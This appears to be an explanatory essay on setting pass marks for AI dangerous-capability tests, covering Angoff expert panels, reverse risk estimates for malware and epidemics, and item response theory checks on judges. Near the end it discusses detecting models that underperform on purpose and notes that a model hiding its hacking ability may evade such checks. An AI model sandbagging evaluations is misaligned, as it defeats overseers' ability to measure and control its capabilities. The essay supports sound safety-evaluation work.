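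Judges could also use existing models. If experts agree that one model was safe and a later one dangerous, a just-dangerous model probably lies between them, and judges could study both models' attempts at practice tasks to picture it. This approach is more plausible if AI improves in small steps. Shah and colleagues assume for their safety planning that general ability will not make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort increase gradually.

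It is hard to know which models were safe or dangerous. OpenAI raised its rating for biological and chemical risk to high during 2025, but a company may do that as a precaution, before it knows whether a model has reached the threshold. If the company based its rating mainly on test scores, using that rating to set the next cut score would be circular. A trial with people, like the laboratory trial in 2025, gives a better reference point. But there are few such trials, and a panel would also need one in which the model clearly helped.

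Someone could accept all these objections and still prefer a rough cut score to an unexplained decision, because critics can see which ratings they dispute. This is a good reason to write the judgments down, but a less convincing reason to rely on the total, because a cut score that is too high can reassure people about a dangerous model for years. Other methods, including one that reverses the question, can also produce an explained standard.

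### Asking how much a test result raises the risk

An Angoff judge imagines a dangerous model and estimates its test results. Experts could instead start with a model's results and estimate how dangerous it is, as Murray, Papadatos and colleagues did in their 2025 workshop on hacking tasks.

The experts considered a criminal group that had already gained access to a large American company's systems. Professional forecasters had put the criminals' chance of creating working malware without AI at 25%. The experts were given this figure and estimated the chance with help from models of increasing ability. The table gives the two discussion groups' final averages, calculated from the experts' individual answers.

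| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team's time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

These averages come from seven experts for the two easiest tasks and five for the others. Both groups thought that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would help the criminals, but group A expected it to raise their chances by 47 percentage points and group B by 13. Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill and would benefit greatly. Group B doubted that the puzzles resembled real attacks and thought that using a model well is a rare skill.

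By the second task, before they discussed it, every member of group A gave a higher estimate than anyone in group B. Discussion may have widened this gap, but it can't be the whole explanation unless talking about the first task was enough to cause it. The experts also made different assumptions about the model. Some asked whether it could solve the task consistently or only once, and whether it needed several attempts.

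These estimates can produce a cut score without anybody imagining a just-dangerous model. Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous if it raises the criminals' chance of success to 35%. By group A's estimates, a model crosses this threshold if it can solve Network Tools, which took the fastest human team 42 minutes, while by group B's it must solve Frog WAF, which took five and a half hours. If the threshold were 50%, group A would require a model to solve Just Another Pickle Jail, and group B wouldn't consider a model dangerous even if it solved all five tasks. Reversing the question therefore doesn't remove the disagreement about what test results mean.

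Murray, Quarks and colleagues extended the method to a whole ransomware attack on a small company. Nine experts estimated the chance of success at various steps, the number of attackers, how often each would attack, and the damage. They disagreed much more about the last three than about the chances of success, and their disagreement about those three grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, and another expert gave the same estimate for every task, however difficult. The researchers advised against using their exact numbers for decisions.

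In 2026, Lorenz and Fritz repeated both studies with language models playing the experts. For the malware question, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Nobody knows the true chances, and the language models' estimates may rest on the same assumptions as group A's, so the closer agreement doesn't show that group A was right.

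The repeat of the ransomware study revealed that a question about ransom payments was ambiguous. The question was about victims who paid, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the average payment over all attacks, including those in which the victim paid nothing. Rewording the question removed most of the difference between the simulated and human estimates. Language models could help find such ambiguities before a human panel meets, whichever question the panel will answer.

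### Risk estimates in biology

In the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the written virology test, and to 1.25% if AI instead enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus.

These answers fit together badly. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus is a far more direct sign of danger than doing well on a written test, so it should raise the estimate by more. The difference between the medians is small and could be noise, but the experts seem to have read a great deal into the test, considering that novices in the laboratory trial got no measurable benefit from AI. (A model could still help people who already have laboratory skills, which the trial didn't examine.)

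Parry and colleagues asked a similar question about the trial itself. Before the results were known, their 77 forecasters put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with a model's help and 5% without it, the median risk rose to 0.7%. If half the novices succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

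After learning the real results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, although most forecasters had greatly overestimated how much the models would help. Their estimates for the imagined trials also moved much closer together. The trial may have settled some disagreements, but the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, which could have had the same effect.

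Righetti estimated that if AI crossed the thresholds for laboratory skills and planning, and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the second figure. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti and the reviewers thus agreed fairly well that the risk would rise six- or sevenfold, but were very unsure of the level it would start from or reach. Experts may therefore find it easier to apply a threshold defined by a relative increase in risk than one defined by an absolute probability.

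### Which question experts can answer better

Both questions require experts to judge how success on a test relates to harm in the world, which is the main source of disagreement. But the reverse question requires less imagination, because experts can see a real model's results on every task and don't have to decide which of many possible just-dangerous models to picture.

Experts therefore seem better placed to answer the reverse question once a model exists, if the question concerns something a trial can measure, such as the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks. Their answers can still be badly wrong, as the forecasts for the 2025 trial were, but others can check and correct them. Estimates of the chance of an epidemic are much harder to check. Jackson and colleagues point out that such estimates concern catastrophes that haven't happened, and are meant to help prevent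 them.

The Angoff question remains useful for setting a cut score in advance. Experts can also answer the reverse question in advance by considering invented sets of results, but they have to imagine the models that produced them. A panel could answer both questions and compare its answers. If its Angoff cut score is 24 out of 40, but the same judges think a model with typical results totaling 15 would already cross the threshold, they should find out why the two differ before anyone uses either number.

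Nobody appears to have directly compared the accuracy of the two questions. Researchers could do so using a harmless skill, because they could find real models on both sides of the threshold. For example, a model might count as "capable" if it enables a quarter of people who have never programmed to build a working booking website in a day.

The researchers would choose six models with different strengths, run each one on 40 programming tasks, and give each to 100 randomly chosen beginners. A hundred people per model is about enough to tell a success rate of 25% from one of 10%. Before seeing how the beginners did, one group of experts would read the threshold's description and give Angoff ratings for the 40 tasks. Another group would see each model's results, without its name, and estimate what percentage of beginners it would help to succeed. The score at which those estimates reach 25%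 would be the second group's cut score.

Suppose the results were as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| Model | Tasks solved, out of 40 | Beginners who built the website |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4% |
| 2 | 12 | 9% |
| 3 | 17 | 18% |
| 4 | 22 | 29% |
| 5 | 28 | 45% |
| 6 | 33 | 60% |

The right cut score would be between 18 and 22. If the Angoff group had chosen 29, it would have missed two capable models. If the other group had chosen 15, it would have flagged one model that lacked the capability. On a danger test, flagging that one model would be much better than missing the two capable ones.

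The experiment could also test the judges' imagination by comparing their rating for each task with the success rates of the models closest to the threshold. If models 3 and 4 solved very different tasks, that would show that the problem with models A and B occurs in practice. The judges should include some people who know programming beginners well and some who test models, to show which kind of knowledge matters more.

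Good results with websites wouldn't prove that experts can do the same for cyberattacks or biological weapons, because they know much more about beginners than about attackers. But poor results would be a strong reason to doubt their ratings on those subjects. Researchers already planning another trial like the one in 2025 could run a smaller version by asking half their forecasters to give Angoff ratings and the other half to predict the outcome from the models' test results.

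## Checking and correcting the judgments with results from real models

An experiment like that takes months, but a panel can learn something about its judges in a day or two, because existing models can attempt tasks like the ones on a dangerous-capability test. The organizers can hide the results and ask the judges to predict them. They can also use the results to check whether each judge's ratings describe a single candidate. Or they can show the judges the results before the final round.

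### Predicting hidden results

The organizers choose an existing model and about 20 practice tasks, and run the model on them in the setup that the danger test will use. Each judge then answers the usual rating question about this model instead of a just-dangerous one. Maurer, Alexander and colleagues (1991) made a similar check for ordinary tests in *Methodological and Psychometric Issues in Setting Cutoff Scores Using the Angoff Method*. They compared judges' ratings with an estimated "true" score for each item, and found that experts gave more accurate and more reliable ratings than non-experts.

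The model has to attempt each task many times, because if it has an even chance of success, a rate based on ten attempts will typically be off by 16 percentage points. Where a rating covers ten attempts, the testers can use 50 single attempts to estimate pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. At $10 an attempt, that would cost about $10,000 for 20 tasks.

The invented example below uses only five tasks. All figures are percentages, and a miss is how far a prediction is from the model's real success rate, in either direction.

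| Practice task | Model's success rate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 85 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| 4 | 20 | 35 | 35 | 40 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| **Average** | **45** | **49** | **60** | **45** |
| **Average miss** | | **12** | **15** | **36** |

Judge A ranks the tasks correctly by difficulty but gives ratings too close to the middle. Judge B also ranks them correctly but expects too much of the model on every task. Judge C's average is exactly right, but only because large errors in both directions happened to cancel.

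Giving more accurate judges more weight can make a cut score worse. A standard rule weights each judge by one divided by their average squared miss, which would give A 57% of the weight, B 37% and C 6%. The weighted panel would overestimate the model by 7.8 points on average, compared with 6.3 points if all three judges counted equally. The weights depend on accuracy on single tasks, but the cut score depends on the total, where C's large misses happened to partly offset each other. That luck probably wouldn't last, so this result isn't a reason to trust C.

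Five tasks are also too few to assess an individual judge. With the error sizes assumed earlier for a typical judge (10 points for errors that all judges share on a task, and 15 for random error), a judge's average error is uncertain by about 8 points after five tasks and 4 points after 20. The average error of a 12-member panel is uncertain by only about 2.4 points after 20 tasks. The exercise therefore measures the judges' shared bias more precisely than the bias of any one judge.

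Retraining the judges is safer than weighting their ratings. The organizers show the judges the real results, discuss the largest errors, and repeat the exercise with new tasks. If judge B's ratings are still 15 points too high, the organizers could leave them out or subtract 15 points from them. They should write down the rule for this before anyone rates the danger test. Otherwise, they could choose whichever correction gives the cut score they want.

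If the judges knew the model's name, the exercise would be too easy, as it was for the language-model panels in the previous section. Someone who hasn't seen the results should describe the existing model without naming it, in the same form as the description of the just-dangerous one. Doing this for a weak model and a strong one would show whether the judges' bias changes with the model's ability. If it does, a correction measured on today's models may not suit a stronger one.

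### Whether one level of ability fits the ratings

The Rasch model, introduced earlier, gives the probability of success from a candidate's ability θ and an item's difficulty b. A fuller version, the three-parameter model, is

probability of success = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here c is the chance that a very weak candidate succeeds by guessing. The discrimination a measures how sharply success rises with ability near the item's difficulty. Setting a to 1 and c to 0 gives the Rasch model. The two-parameter model keeps a and drops c, which suits a hacking task that nobody can solve by guessing.

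Van der Linden (1981), in *A latent trait method for determining inconsistencies*, used such models to check each judge separately, and Wyse later did much the same for whole panels. The method finds the ability at which a candidate's expected total score equals the sum of the judge's ratings, then compares that candidate's chance of success on each item with the judge's rating.

For example, a judge might rate three tasks with Rasch difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The ratings add up to 1.5, which is the expected total of a candidate with an ability of 0.

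| Difficulty | Candidate of ability 0 | Judge's rating | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| **Total or average** | **1.50** | **1.5** | **0.09** |

The judge's total is right for this candidate, but the ratings miss by 0.09 on average. Van der Linden also defined an index of consistency, to help organizers decide whether a standard is consistent enough to use. If E is the average miss and M is the largest average miss the judge could have made, then

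C = 1 − E / M

The largest possible error in a rating was 0.73 for the first task, 0.50 for the second and 0.73 for the third. Their average, M, is 0.65, so C is 0.87, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent judge.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge who ignored difficulty and wrote 0.5 for all three tasks would still score 0.76 on the index. Organizers should calculate what a constant rating would have scored on their own test and compare the judges' scores with that.

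In *Assessing Inconsistencies in Standard Setting with the Angoff or Nedelsky Technique* (van der Linden, 1982), eight Angoff judges rated a 25-question physics test that 156 tenth-grade pupils had taken. Only 18 of the questions fitted the Rasch model well enough to use. The judges made serious errors, and van der Linden suggests that judges often give an easy item a low probability and a hard one a high probability. (Nine judges who used the Nedelsky method, another way of setting pass marks by judging multiple-choice questions, did considerably worse.)

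*Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* applied the three-parameter model at the University of Nottingham. Eight members of the medical faculty rated two 90-question tests taken by 358 final-year students. The judges' average errors ranged from 0.10 to 0.16, and their consistency indexes from 0.74 to 0.83. The study concludes that the judges were fairly consistent and that their errors were not serious.

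The ratings it prints, which cover 20 questions from each test and two judges per test, are less reassuring. In three of the four sets, the judge's error would have been smaller if they had given every question their own average rating. This was true even of the most consistent judge on the first test, whose error on those questions was 0.15, compared with 0.10 for a constant rating of 0.60. Twenty questions out of 90 may not be typical, but "fairly consistent" seems too generous a description of the individual judges.

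The eight judges' average ratings correlated with the calculated probabilities at 0.83 and 0.84, much more strongly than the individual judges' ratings did. This suggests that averaging canceled out many individual errors. A judge's poor consistency is therefore a reason to ask about particular ratings, but not always a reason to exclude the judge.

High consistency doesn't prove accuracy either. On the three tasks above, a judge who wrote 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50 would be perfectly consistent, because the ratings describe a candidate with an ability of 1. But if the just-dangerous model's ability is 0, the judge's cut score is 0.6 tasks too high. DeMauro and Powers (1993), in *Logical Consistency of the Angoff Method of Standard Setting*, proposed consistency as a minimum requirement that nearly everyone might accept, and it shouldn't be treated as more than that.

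The check can also wrongly flag a good judge, because it assumes that one level of ability determines success on every task, while just-dangerous models may have different strengths. In the earlier example with models A and B, the right rating was 50% for all four tasks. If models in general succeed much less often at building the data-stealing tool than at breaking into a website, a judge who correctly wrote 50% for both would look inconsistent.

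Organizers could tell judges which of their ratings are inconsistent and let them revise those ratings. *The effects of intrajudge consistency feedback in an Angoff standard-setting procedure* (2013) notes that people routinely recommend such feedback but have done few experiments to test it. One risk is that judges will change their ratings just to satisfy the consistency formula.

### What judges do with results they can see

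Exam panels often show judges how real candidates did on each item, because judges struggle without this data. Some critics see the need for data as a fatal flaw in the Angoff method. Others accept the practice but worry that judges rely too heavily on the data.

*Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise* (Clauser, Mee and Baldwin, 2009) reports two studies for a medical licensing exam in which judges rated the items, saw data on candidates' results, and could then revise their ratings. The researchers gave them accurate data for some items and altered data for others. The judges changed their ratings substantially for both kinds of item.

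This is troubling because the judges were experts on the subject. If they had been combining the data with their own knowledge, they should have discounted at least the figures that made no sense. They may have known little about item difficulty, which would make it reasonable to trust the data, but would also leave little reason to trust their original ratings.

Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013), in *The Impact of Process Instructions on Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*, told three panels of judges that some of the performance data were wrong, without saying which. These judges relied on the data less than judges in similar studies had. But whether a figure was accurate still made little apparent difference to how much they changed their judgments, so the warning seems to have made them more cautious about all the data instead of better at spotting errors.

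*The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores* (Margolis and Clauser, 2014) examined 18 panels that set cut scores for three medical licensing exams. Every panel's cut score changed significantly after the judges saw examinee performance data, and in most cases the failure rate changed meaningfully. The judges' ratings also generally became more similar.

The main objection, from Rogers and Ricker, is that judges drift toward what candidates currently achieve or, at worst, simply copy the data. In an earlier dissertation with the same title, Margolis (2011) answered that final cut scores had not shifted systematically, which suggests that judges weren't simply matching the data. This is fair evidence against wholesale copying, because most candidates for a medical license are better than borderline, so copying their success rates would usually raise the cut score.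 But it doesn't address the experiments with false data, because judges can accept wrong figures for single items without systematically shifting the total if some figures are too high and others too low.

The data worked better with the panel that rated the fitness-instructor tests, improving its ratings of individual questions but barely moving its pass mark. The chairperson had explained that the figures described all the students, not borderline ones, and that the ratings didn't have to match them. The judges also still differed in how much they expected. But the data were genuine, so nobody could tell whether the judges would have noticed a false figure.

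If judges copy the results they see, the cut score on a danger test could drift upward as AI improves. Suppose a just-dangerous model would have a 60% chance of succeeding at each of 20 tasks. Judges who know this would set the cut score at 12. They then see that the best current model succeeds 40% of the time and move their estimates halfway toward that figure, which lowers the cut score to 10. A year later, another panel with the same initial estimates sees results from a model that succeeds 80% of the time and also moves halfway. Its cut score is 14, so a model that solves 13 tasks counts as safe even though it is past the true threshold of 12.

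False figures can also arise by accident. A model may score 0% on a task because the practice server crashed, or 100% because the automatic check accepted a wrong answer. Judges who accept the figures without question won't catch these errors.

It is safest to show the judges results only for practice tasks. If they need more help, the organizers could show results for a random half of the danger test and compare how the ratings change on the two halves. The results should cover at least two models of different ability and include records of failed attempts. The organizers should also ask for a reason whenever a judge changes a rating by more than about 10 points. "The model got 40%" isn't a reason, because the judges are estimating how a just-dangerous model would do, and the tested model may be more or less capable.

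### How far the tools carry over to AI

Checking consistency requires many models, because it depends on a good estimate of each task's difficulty, while predicting hidden results requires only one or two. Human exams have hundreds or thousands of test-takers, but a private test of hacking or biology may have been run on only a dozen models.

The closest application to dangerous abilities is *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND. It applied item response theory to tests of biology knowledge and skills that could serve both medicine and weapons. Many of the tasks are no longer informative, but a group of harder ones still separates the models. Recent gains were mostly in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

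This means that a panel's practice tasks become less useful as models improve. If every model solves a task, a judge who predicts that a strong model will solve it has shown very little skill. Old results can also mislead judges, because the tasks on which models have recently improved matter most for the cut score.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used far more models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitting the two-parameter model to 192 language models' answers to about 5,000 items from eight benchmarks. These benchmarks measure whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. They don't measure dangerous ability, so the results show how the method works on AI but not where a danger threshold lies.

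A single ability explained only 47% of the variation in the models' results across the benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Some of the benchmarks reward opposite behavior, so a single ability might explain more of the variation on a danger test made up of similar hacking tasks. But a test that mixes hacking, deception and planning could easily measure several abilities too, so its organizers should check each type of task separately.

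The Rasch model also failed on all eight benchmarks, because the items differed about tenfold in how sharply they separated stronger models from weaker ones. Estimating those differences was hard even with 192 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used half the models to pick the 25 sharpest items, then checked those items on the other half. The items kept only 28% of their apparent sharpness on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding assumptions about which sharpness values were plausible raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

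Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise the problem more generally in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*. AI tests usually have fewer test-takers and far more items than human tests, and the distribution of the models' abilities may be lopsided or clustered instead of following a bell curve. They simulated 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks and compared four ways of fitting item response models. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities were unevenly spread.

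A rough calculation shows what this means for a small private test. Suppose 12 models, each with an even chance on a task, have tried it once. Even if the organizers somehow knew every model's ability exactly, the standard error of the task's difficulty would be

1 / √(12 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.58

A candidate with a true 50% chance could then easily appear to have a 36% or 64% chance. The judge in the three-task example missed by 13 points, which would be impossible to distinguish from noise on any one task. Errors in the estimated difficulties also make the tasks appear to vary more in difficulty than they do, so a good judge's ratings can seem too close to the middle. Running each model more times makes its success rates more precise but doesn't add models, and several of the 12 may be versions of the same one.

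Another problem is that the formula can't estimate the difficulty of tasks that no model has solved. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which every model had the same result. A danger test may contain many unsolved tasks, and there is no data for checking the judges' ratings of them.

A task can also be harder for one family of models than for another of equal overall ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) describes a way to look for this on a benchmark of harmful requests, by grouping models by estimated ability and comparing different kinds of model within each group. If their success rates on an item differ, something besides that ability is affecting the results. The item then has no single difficulty to compare with a judge's estimate.

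Before using models' results to grade the judges, the organizers need to know that the models were trying. Item response theory can help, because a model that fails easy items and passes hard ones produces an unlikely pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extremely cautious, either on every item or only on some. A test for unlikely patterns caught at least 80% of the runs in which models were told to be cautious on only some items, while wrongly flagging 10% of normal models. It caught only 35% of the runs in which they were told to be cautious on every item, because those results looked like an ordinary model's at a different level of ability. Comparing the model with its own earlier results caught 84% of those runs. These models were following a simple instruction to refuse more, so a model that had learned to hide its hacking ability might be much harder to catch.

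These checks and corrections require results for each task, not just total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish these results. If a dangerous-capability test is secret, it would be enough to share them with the panel's organizers and an outside reviewer, with tasks identified only by number.

### When to reject a cut score

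Few panels will have enough data for every check, but some findings are serious enough on their own. The organizers should not use a cut score if any of the following is true:

- On hidden results, the panel's average predictions are no better than one constant rating for every task. Judges who can't tell easy tasks from hard ones have little basis for saying what a just-dangerous model would solve.
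- The panel consistently overestimates existing models, and retraining doesn't help. An average error of 10 points moves the cut score of a 40-task test by four tasks.
- The ratings for the harder tasks describe a much abler model than the ratings for the easier ones. On a test with mostly hard tasks, the cut score is then probably too high.
- Seeing real results moved the cut score a long way, and the judges can't explain their changes except by pointing to the figures.
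- Evidence from outside the test contradicts the cut score. For example, a trial shows that a model gives novices the help described in the threshold, yet the model scores well below the cut score.

The last of these should override the judges' view, however strongly they agree. It will also be the rarest, because such trials are expensive and most models never go through one.

After rejecting a cut score, the developer still has to decide what to do with the next model. Until a new panel has met, it can use the lowest total among the judges who predicted the hidden results well. This is better than recalculating the total until it looks reasonable, which would defeat the purpose of having a panel.
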